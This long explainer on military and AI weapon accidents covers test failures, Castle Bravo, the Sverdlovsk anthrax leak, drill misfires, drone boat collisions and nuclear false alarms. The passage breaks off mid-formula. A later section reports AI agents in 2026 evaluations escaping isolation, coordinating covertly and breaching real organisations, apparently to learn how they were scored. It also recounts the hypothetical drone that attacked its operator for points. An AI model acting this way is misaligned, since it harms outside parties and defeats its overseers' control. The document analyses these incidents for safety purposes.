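# Accidents with military AI and other new weapons: test failures, false alarms and human error

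## What counts as an accidental use of a weapon

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled and a second one rammed its side, flew over the deck and dropped back into the sea. Officials were still trying to fix a software glitch when the boats collided, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), reprinted from Reuters.

An accidental use of a weapon is an event in which a weapon fires, escapes or causes harm although nobody with authority meant it to, or strikes something nobody meant to strike. Since the 1950s, such events have involved nuclear bombs, germs grown for war, missiles, computer code and, most recently, software that picks out targets. The boat collision was one of the milder events because nobody fired anything and the damage was to boats.

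The US Department of Defense uses a narrower definition. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its policy directive on weapons that can select targets by themselves, defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduces the 2012 wording in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). That version covered only force that resulted in damage. Under the newer wording, a missile that attacks the wrong aircraft and misses would seem to count too. The boat collision fits neither version, since nobody used force, and the directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. The broader definition is more useful than the department's for studying accidents, because a fault that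 wrecks a boat in a test may be the same fault that later kills someone.

### Accidents, disobedience and honest mistakes

Three other kinds of event often get mixed up with accidents.

Unauthorised use is the deliberate use of a weapon by someone who has no permission to use it, such as a missile crew that launches without an order or a hacker who takes over an armed drone.

In a deliberate use on false information, someone with authority orders an attack and the weapon works as it should, but the order is based on wrong facts. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief made up largely of invented but plausible scenarios, describes insurgents who paint patterns on the roofs of school buses so that American image-recognition software marks them as enemy vehicles. In the scenario, analysts order strikes that kill 140 children. This is also an accidental use, since nobody meant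 to hit a school bus. But if a commander retaliates against a nuclear attack that never took place, his missiles land where he aimed them, so it would be odd to call the launch an accident, though the result could be worse than any accident on record. The usual cause of that mistake is a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not taking place.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side mistakes an event for a deliberate escalation and the conflict grows as a result. Another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios includes most of these categories within a few minutes. Missile-defence software misclassifies an odd glare over the Bering Strait as a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The interceptor launch is an accidental use, the Chinese order is a deliberate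 use based on false information, and the whole chain is inadvertent escalation.

The distinctions matter mostly because the remedies differ. A lock on a weapon stops a crew from using it against orders, but it doesn't stop a commander who holds the key from using it by mistake because the map is wrong.

### Always and never

A weapon must always work when someone with authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", and his fellow political scientist Scott Sagan took up the phrase in a passage that a blog reproduces as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan thought the American nuclear commands faced an impossible job. For deterrence, political leaders wanted forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year, but they also wanted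 no accidents and no launches without orders.

A measure that serves one demand can weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief from setting it off, but it also stops a loyal crew whose code never arrives. Keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air prevents an enemy from destroying them on the runway, but any flight could crash with its weapons aboard. Other safeguards, such as better crew training and sensors that more reliably tell an airliner from a fighter, serve both demands.

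The Department of Defense wants its autonomous weapons to have a low probability of failure. The glossary in its current policy defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", without giving a figure, while the weapon still does its job. A weapon that never engaged anything would carry the least risk, but it would not meet this definition.

Senior officials can also add pressure on the "always" side. On September 28, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War), signed a memo on weapons against drones. It instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The instruction is reasonable, since troops without a working defence can die too, but it shifts the balance between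 "always" and "never" towards "always".

### From design to the field

A weapon passes through several stages before and after it reaches troops, and an accident can start at any of them.

Engineers will make mistakes in both the requirements and the code when they design a weapon. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at the lowest of those rates it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most of them are presumably harmless, but nobody has identified all the harmful ones.

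*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, distinguishes the main types of weapons tests. Contractors and the government run developmental tests before initial production to get feedback on a system's design and check whether it meets its technical specification. The government then runs operational tests before full-rate production to see whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The Defense Department traditionally does its initial operational testing on units from an early, small production run. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how well it destroys targets.

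Tests can lead to accidents in two ways. Some accidents happen during the test itself, as with the Navy boats, because a test puts an immature machine near people and property. Others happen later, when a test has left out some condition of real use and the weapon has passed with an undetected fault.

The next step is fielding, which the Department of Defense defines as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests or exercises. The definition includes prototypes, so a fielded weapon may be unfinished. Most autonomous weapons that go beyond a few exempt uses need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's counter-drone memo adds interim approvals, which let operators use a system before its longer-term documentation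 is complete if tests point to low or manageable risk.

Updates and maintenance can also lead to accidents. A weapon whose software has changed is, strictly speaking, no longer the weapon that passed the tests, so the Department of Defense requires further testing after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It also asks for monitoring in case the weapon's surroundings change while the weapon stays the same. The newest concern is code written by AI tools. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8, 2026, developers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Maintenance carries an older risk because it puts technicians near live weapons.

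### Who can stop it

Whether a fault turns into a disaster depends a good deal on whether a person can catch it. Scharre describes three kinds of human control.

- In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task and then waits for a person to approve the next one. People often call this having a human "in the loop".
- In supervised autonomous operation, the machine keeps going by itself while a person watches and can halt it (a human "on the loop").
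- In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch the machine and step in soon enough to matter (a human "out of the loop").

A household thermostat is fully autonomous in this sense while its owner is away. She finds out how it behaved when she comes home.

Scharre counts the HARM, a homing missile that attacks radars, as semi-autonomous because someone sends it at a particular radar. He counts the Harpy, an Israeli munition, as fully autonomous because it loiters over a wide area and attacks the enemy radars it detects there. Supervised weapons are mostly used for defence. When many missiles attack a ship at once, a person may not have time to approve each shot. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons used for this purpose from its senior review if they target objects and not people.

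According to Scharre, to keep control of an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do where he uses it, including when it will fail, and correct it when it stops doing what he intended. A system fails in this sense when it does not do what the operator intended, even if it follows its program exactly.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a bad prediction may cause only one bad shot, because the weapon stops before the next and the operator gets a chance to notice. Scharre points out that this assumes the operator has enough information to make a real decision and isn't just clicking "approve". With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can correct a mistake until the mission is over, so the outcome depends entirely on the prediction. That raises the weapon's damage potential, which is the harm a failing system can do before a person can stop it. Supervised weapons fall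 somewhere in between, depending on speed. Scharre compares them to a self-driving car in dense highway traffic, where handing an inattentive passenger a steering wheel gives her only "the illusion of control". The Department of Defense's definition likewise requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs.

AI failures can be sorted the same way. Arnold and Toner name three kinds: failures of robustness, where unusual inputs make a system malfunction; failures of specification, where the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer wanted; and failures of assurance, where people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Robustness and specification failures are mainly problems of prediction, and assurance failures are problems of correction.

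In practice, which of the three kinds of control a weapon falls under can depend on orders as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of policy could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon without changing its hardware.

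The official definitions are also unclear in places. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's analysis gives the example of a formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the individual tanks that the swarm then hunts down are still targets that a person chose. If they aren't, hitting the wrong one looks much more like an accident. A White House memorandum has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so some of these definitions may change.

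Military use of AI is moving towards less human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would start actions and people would monitor them. At present, people start them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, which is about future systems, because the official was talking about current ones.

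### What makes a weapon new

A weapon counts as new here when people have little experience of operating it, when its effects are uncertain, or when its users have not been trained to handle it. When it was built matters much less. Nuclear bombs were new in this sense in the 1950s, and a fighter can still be new in some respects after years in service. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22s first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how crossing the line would affect the software.

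The same goes for an old system used in a new setting. Arnold and Toner warn that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction in contexts that differ, even subtly, from those they were designed for. Engineers call such a difference distribution shift. The Department of Defense similarly requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers them.

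### Gaps in the record

It is hard to say how often weapons go off by accident, as the boat collision illustrates. The video leaves little doubt about what happened. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes a black boat coming in fast from starboard, hitting a wave and riding over the bow of a motionless grey one. Dawn reported that a single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both played a part in the collision, and that the Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it publicly.

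Claims like this can also come to sound more certain as people repeat them. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the collision under *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025). The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the collision to software glitches and leaves out the human error. A researcher who counted causes from the database would therefore classify this case as a machine failure, on weaker grounds than the original report gave.

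Secrecy makes all of this worse. Even the rules can be hard to see. The latest targeting doctrine is unclassified, yet NDTV reported that the public has access to nothing newer than the 2018 version. There are stronger reasons to hide accidents, which can embarrass a service, threaten a contract or show an enemy a weakness. Near misses are probably the most under-reported events, because they leave no wreckage or casualties for a journalist to ask about. Arnold and Toner put sharing information on accidents and near misses among their main recommendations. Until militaries do more of that, a list of known accidents can show how weapons go wrong, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times the same weapons ran without trouble, which militaries rarely publish.

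## Weapons that fire or escape during tests, drills and inspections

Accidents in tests and drills are easier to reconstruct than most, because somebody is usually taking measurements or keeping a log. The best-known explanation can still be wrong, as seems to have happened with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that exposed hundreds of people to radiation after scientists misjudged what the explosion would do.

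### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, American scientists exploded a nuclear device named Shrimp at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and got 15. Brookings puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons. The yield was at least double either prediction, and Castle Bravo remains the largest American nuclear test.

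The usual explanation concerns Shrimp's fuel, a lithium compound that contained both a lighter form of lithium, lithium-6, and a heavier one, lithium-7. According to Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, the designers wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms would react. Fast neutrons can break lithium-7 apart and release tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so an overlooked lithium-7 reaction could in principle make a bomb stronger than its designers expected. Physicists also knew little about the reaction at the time. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it produces tritium grew more than sixfold.

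But Bates and Chadwick (2024) argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. Both work at Los Alamos, where Shrimp was designed. When the laboratory recalculated Bravo with modern codes, the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. They then asked colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, for an independent check, and Livermore's codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they admit that this is speculation and that the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper doesn't include the new calculations, so outsiders can't check them. Still, agreement between two laboratories using separate codes is better evidence than the recollections on which the old explanation partly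 rests.

The high yield also explains less of the harm than people tend to assume. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the radiation exposures, describes a radio message that the designers' laboratory sent the task force 11 days before the test. The message gave a maximum yield that the designers did not expect but thought safety planners should allow for, and the actual yield of 15 megatons did not exceed it. The task force's rule was to protect people against the maximum yield and property against the most likely one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had aircraft stay far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

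Nobody left a similar margin for fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion. According to one theory at the time, based on small Nevada explosions set off on towers or in the air, most of the debris from a surface explosion would be in the stem of the mushroom cloud. Bravo went off on a coral reef, so its fireball carried pulverised coral into the stratosphere. In 1956, aircraft flying through the clouds of similar explosions measured radiation 5 to 10 times stronger in the head than in the stem. The Bravo forecasters had not taken proper account of the head. Another group of scientists had scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada, but their predicted pattern also missed the inhabited atolls. This is an early case of distribution shift, in which methods based on one kind of explosion failed on another.

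Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the expected yield. A test of about 7 megatons later in the same series produced a cloud 94,000 feet high that spread 45 miles across in ten minutes, similar to Bravo's. They also reject the claim Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made to the press a month after Bravo that an unexpected shift in the wind was to blame. At the altitudes that mattered, the wind was only about 10 degrees off the forecast. As employees of Los Alamos and a defence agency, Kunkle and Ristvet may have been inclined to defend the task force, but their argument about the cloud rests on measurements, and they criticise the task force elsewhere.

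Some of that criticism concerns the hours after the explosion, when a warning arrived and officers didn't trust it. Shrimp exploded at 6:45 a.m. By about 10, powder was falling on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, about 125 miles away. Farther east, on Rongerik, an automatic radiation monitor went off its scale at 2:50 p.m. The American weathermen who looked after it had no radiation training, and their message took over an hour to reach the command ship. By then, the crew of a search aircraft had reported clean air at a time when they should have been near Rongerik, but they had changed their route and never passed close to it. Officers also knew that this type of monitor often broke down, so they waited for more flights. They ordered two urgent surveys that evening, but mistakes in procedure held up both messages in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

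The next morning Captain Louis Chrestensen, an Air Force radiation monitor, flew to Rongerik, measured dangerous levels and began to evacuate its 28 servicemen on his own initiative. The Navy evacuated Rongelap on March 3 and Utirik Atoll on March 4.

By early estimates, the 64 people from Rongelap had received about 130,000 milliroentgens of radiation from outside the body, some 33 times the limit for the task force's personnel. Eighteen people on a fishing trip to a nearby atoll received about 80,000, and the 154 people on Utirik about 17,000. Officers expected the people of Ailuk, an atoll with a listed population of 401, to receive several times the limit, but decided not to evacuate them, even though ships were available. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed people on the islands. Only 264 people, including servicemen, were evacuated, so the total presumably includes everyone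 on Ailuk.

The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the Fukuryu Maru, about 85 miles east of the explosion. The boat was outside the official Danger Area, but the Americans had drawn that boundary mainly to keep foreign observers away, so it was a poor guide to where fallout might land. Radar searches before the test missed the boat. Its radio operator died that September, and American doctors attributed his death more to his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions, than to the radiation.

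The long-term harm is harder to count. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). Not all of these cancers can be attributed to Bravo, because some would have occurred anyway and the islands also received fallout from other tests. Kunkle and Ristvet nevertheless consider it beyond doubt that the fallout made the people of Rongelap ill, especially the children.

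### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Castle Bravo explosion was planned, but the release of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was an accident. A military plant there, Compound 19, produced anthrax for use as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons. The plant ran day and night inside the city limits and relied on filters in its exhaust ducts to keep spores out of the city's air.

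The most detailed account of the leak comes from people inside the Soviet programme. As Biosafety Now's *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens* retells it, workers took out a clogged filter at the end of a shift, as was routine. The supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshev, left a note for the next supervisor to put in a new one, but nobody on the next shift acted on it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a January 2026 review, the plant's machines then ran as usual for several hours, and the spores blew out over a ceramics factory and a nearby town.

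Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* dates the Sverdlovsk anthrax release to April 2, 1979. PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* counts 94 people affected and at least 64 dead, with the first death four days after the release and the last after six weeks. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, and witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The exact figure may never be known because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

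Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Scientific American argues that this secrecy probably led to more deaths, because inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors give the right antibiotics promptly. The secrecy also hindered anyone who later wanted to learn from the accident.

American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the start, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had doubts. He thought the secondhand reports from Soviet doctors were weak evidence, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate.

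To find out whether the victims had eaten the bacteria or breathed them in, Meselson's team spoke to local doctors, visited cemeteries and examined autopsy specimens. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) describes a scientific paper, published in March 1993, that reported evidence that the dead had inhaled spores. This counted against the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, but it did not yet show where the spores had come from.

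Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had been and found, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line, which matched the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Infection Control Today reports that people died up to three miles downwind and some animals more than 25 miles away. Bad meat is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, since people carry meat home in every direction.

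The map and the autopsies show that anthrax escaped into the air from the plant, and this is about as certain as anything in this field. They can't show how it escaped, because a missing filter and a cracked duct would produce the same evidence. The overlooked note is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is insiders' testimony.

### Live missiles in practice firings

Navies practise firing missiles far more often than they fire them. In a drill, a crew may use the same consoles and follow nearly the same steps as in a real launch, with a live missile in the launcher. In two well-known accidents, someone mistook a live system for a practice one.

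The first accident happened in the Aegean Sea on the night of October 1–2, 1992, when the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga and the Turkish destroyer Muavenet were on opposing sides of a NATO exercise. A US appeals court described the events in *Aktepe v. United States* (1997), a lawsuit by Turkish sailors. An officer on the Saratoga planned a simulated attack with Sea Sparrow missiles, the carrier's short-range defensive weapons, and his superiors approved it. Officers then woke the missile crew without warning and ordered the attack, but some of the crew never heard that it was a drill.

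The crew began to prepare a real launch. An operator gave the command "arm and tune", which the men at the consoles understood as an order to arm the missiles for firing. The officers in charge did not realise what the command meant, because the ship had no standard wording to distinguish a practice firing from a real one. The Saratoga fired two live missiles, and both hit the Muavenet, killing five Turkish sailors, including the captain.

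No machine malfunctioned. The officers thought everyone was pretending, while some of the crew thought the attack was real, and neither side noticed the difference even though each could hear what the other said. An attentive supervisor would not necessarily have helped, because the supervisors were listening and misunderstood the command.

On July 1, 2016, a Taiwanese petty officer launched a live missile while he believed he was practising. He was running a simulated firing for an inspection aboard the patrol ship Chin Chiang at Zuoying naval base. According to Taiwan's navy, he had left the system in combat mode instead of training mode, and the man who should have been supervising him had left the control room. The missile, a supersonic anti-ship Hsiung Feng III, flew about 75 kilometres towards mainland China and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat near the Penghu islands. It went through the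 boat without exploding, but killed the captain and injured three of the crew.

One wrong setting should not be enough to launch a missile. A second person at the console could have caught the mistake, or a physical lock on the launcher could have prevented the launch. The accident required a combination of a live missile, the wrong mode and an absent supervisor, which may be why such accidents are rare. Luck partly determines where the missile lands. An Indian BrahMos fired by accident in 2022 came down in Pakistan.

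Unloading the launcher before a drill would prevent accidents like these two, but it raises the always/never dilemma again. A warship at sea may need its missiles at short notice, and unloading them for every exercise would leave it less able to defend itself. The need to stay ready was a much weaker excuse for the Chin Chiang, which was in port.

### Drone boats under test

Autonomous systems may have no crew aboard to notice that something is wrong. The US Navy's collision off California in July 2025 was the second accident of its kind within weeks. In the earlier one, an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. Rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical attention. The autonomous boat's engine had reportedly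 started because someone sent a command by mistake.

The anonymous source who blamed the collision on software failures and human error gave Reuters the same explanation for the capsizing. The source said the problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomous software from outside companies that controlled them. Such connections are a familiar weak point in modular weapons, because the boat and the software may each pass their own tests but process each other's messages incorrectly once connected. This explanation comes from one person, however, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

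After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. L3Harris was one of the companies that supplied the autonomous software. It said that it stood behind the safety of its product, and nobody has shown publicly that its software caused either accident.

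Four people told Reuters that the Navy office that buys the boats was also under review because of a series of setbacks, and could be restructured or closed. The Navy had earlier dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after an inspector general upheld a complaint against him, so his dismissal was not a consequence of the accidents. The programme continued. Congress had just approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels, and the office was already taking proposals for larger ones that could carry containers or conduct strikes.

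Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. Tests are meant for finding this out. When two boats collide during a trial, engineers learn something useful, and the accident does little harm if no one is aboard. The capsizing was more worrying than the collision because the boat under test was tied to one with a man in it.

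### AI agents that left the test

Some software under test can do damage a long way from the test site. In a cyber evaluation, an AI company has its agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) attack practice computers to find out how dangerous the agents' hacking skills are. Although these tests are not weapons trials, the company must contain its agents as a plant that handles anthrax must contain the bacteria, and in 2026 two companies failed to do so.

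On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems from a few days earlier. On July 20, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

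The isolation had failed to stop the agents from reaching one another or a real company. The monitoring was also too slow, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the evaluations. One of the models produced harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed at least some of the breaches months after they happened, so other misconfigured tests may also have gone unnoticed.

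For two weeks, OpenAI paused training meant for models near deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Despite OpenAI's changes, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

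### The drone that did not kill its operator

The most famous story about a military AI test describes events that didn't happen. On June 1, 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations. In his account, the drone earned points by destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone killed the operator because he kept it from earning points. When it was told not to kill him, it destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

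The Air Force denied the story the next day. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reports that its spokesperson Ann Stefanek said no such simulation had taken place and called it a hypothetical thought experiment. Hamilton also corrected himself. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The story therefore illustrates what a badly specified goal might lead to, but it is not a test result.

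Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, argues that even if the story of a drone firing on its operator had been true, it would have been no reason to abandon such weapons. Tests exist to find dangerous behaviour before a weapon reaches the field, and a drone that behaved this way would fail its review. Wood expects developers to hide bad results if every one leads to calls for a ban.

He is right about simulations, in which no real operator dies. But his argument depends on the test being sealed, and the July 2026 evaluations were not. If METR has read the agents' behaviour correctly, OpenAI's agents somewhat resemble Hamilton's drone, because in both cases the scoring led to the problem. The resemblance makes Hamilton's scenario harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it is weak evidence of how often a military system would behave this way, because the scenario was invented and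 the OpenAI case was a single incident with commercial software.

### Which barrier was missing

| Event | Barrier that was missing or failed | How well the cause is known |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | A safety margin in the fallout forecast | Good evidence on the fallout; the high yield remains unexplained |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | An exhaust filter, and a check before restarting the machines | The leak is established; the filter story rests on insiders |
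| Muavenet, 1992 | Clear wording to separate a drill from a real firing | Set out in a court's account |
| Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | Training mode, and a second person at the console | Taiwan's navy gave the cause |
| Navy boats, 2025 | Reliable communication between the boats and outside software | One anonymous source |
| AI evaluations, 2026 | Isolation from real organisations | Company disclosures, plus METR's inquiry for OpenAI |

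Several of these barriers depended on one person remembering or understanding something, such as a note about a filter, the meaning of a command or the position of a switch. Such barriers are cheap, but they fail when that person makes a mistake. If the machine had been unable to start without a filter, the note would have been unnecessary.

Some of the tests also didn't need the dangerous part. A crew can practise a launch with an empty launcher, at least in port, and an AI agent can attack imitation companies on a network not connected to the internet. Removing the hazard is more reliable than asking everyone to handle it carefully. It makes tests less realistic, which is presumably why testers resist it, but the Chin Chiang's inspectors would have learned almost as much from a dummy missile.

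Castle Bravo could not have worked that way, because it was meant to find out what a real explosion would do. The remaining way to protect people was to keep them far away. Before a very large test in 1952, the Americans had evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, because they did not know how the fallout would behave. Afterwards they found no contamination there above background levels. For Castle Bravo in 1954, they relied on a forecast instead and did not evacuate the people of Rongelap.

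## False alarms from warning systems

In 1954, officers on Rongerik doubted a radiation monitor's correct reading. People who watch for nuclear missiles more often have to deal with false alarms. A false alarm is dangerous because it can persuade someone with authority to launch real weapons.

### From the sensor to the president

In 1980, two American senators investigated a run of false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the clearest public account of how a missile warning travelled. Satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and radars on the ground picked up the missile itself some minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that gives warning of an attack, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate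 in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

The satellites and the main radar for spotting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts, so officers could check NORAD's numbers against it.

After that, the response depended on human judgment. If the data were ambiguous, the duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference and could order first steps to protect the forces. The president would have joined a missile attack conference, but nobody had held one by October 1980.

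All this has to happen within minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reckoned that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to Robert Gates's memoirs, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

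### Where to set the threshold

The American satellite system compared each burst of heat with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. Many harmless things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar, so engineers had to set a detection threshold, which is how close a match must be before the system reports it. A threshold that is too low gives officers too many false alarms, but raising it too far makes the system miss launches.

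An invented example shows the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a system gives each day a score for the most missile-like thing it has seen. Scores on ordinary days and on days of attack form two bell curves of the same width, with their peaks about 5.4 standard deviations apart. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Engineers can set the threshold so that the system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 ordinary day in 1,000. Lowering it to catch 99.9% of attacks cuts missed attacks to a tenth but raises false alarms tenfold, to 1 ordinary day in 100.

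A second sensor helps more. Two sensors with the higher threshold and unrelated errors would both give a false alarm on only one ordinary day in a million, and would still both detect about 98% of attacks. This is why the American system combined satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which detect solid objects. But the errors have to be unrelated, and two good sensors can't prevent a false alarm caused by a faulty computer that relays their data to the officers.

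On October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the time of impact was passing. Odom, who was on the line, wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

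Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still unknown and that a falling Soviet space object now seemed a less likely explanation. A year later, Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Investigators may have learned more in between, but the explanation is less certain than the senators made it sound.

Low-level alarms were routine. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, about one every four and a half months.

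### What an alarm is worth

Whether an officer should believe an alarm depends on more than the quality of the system. It also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, which statisticians call the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance of an attack given that the alarm has sounded.

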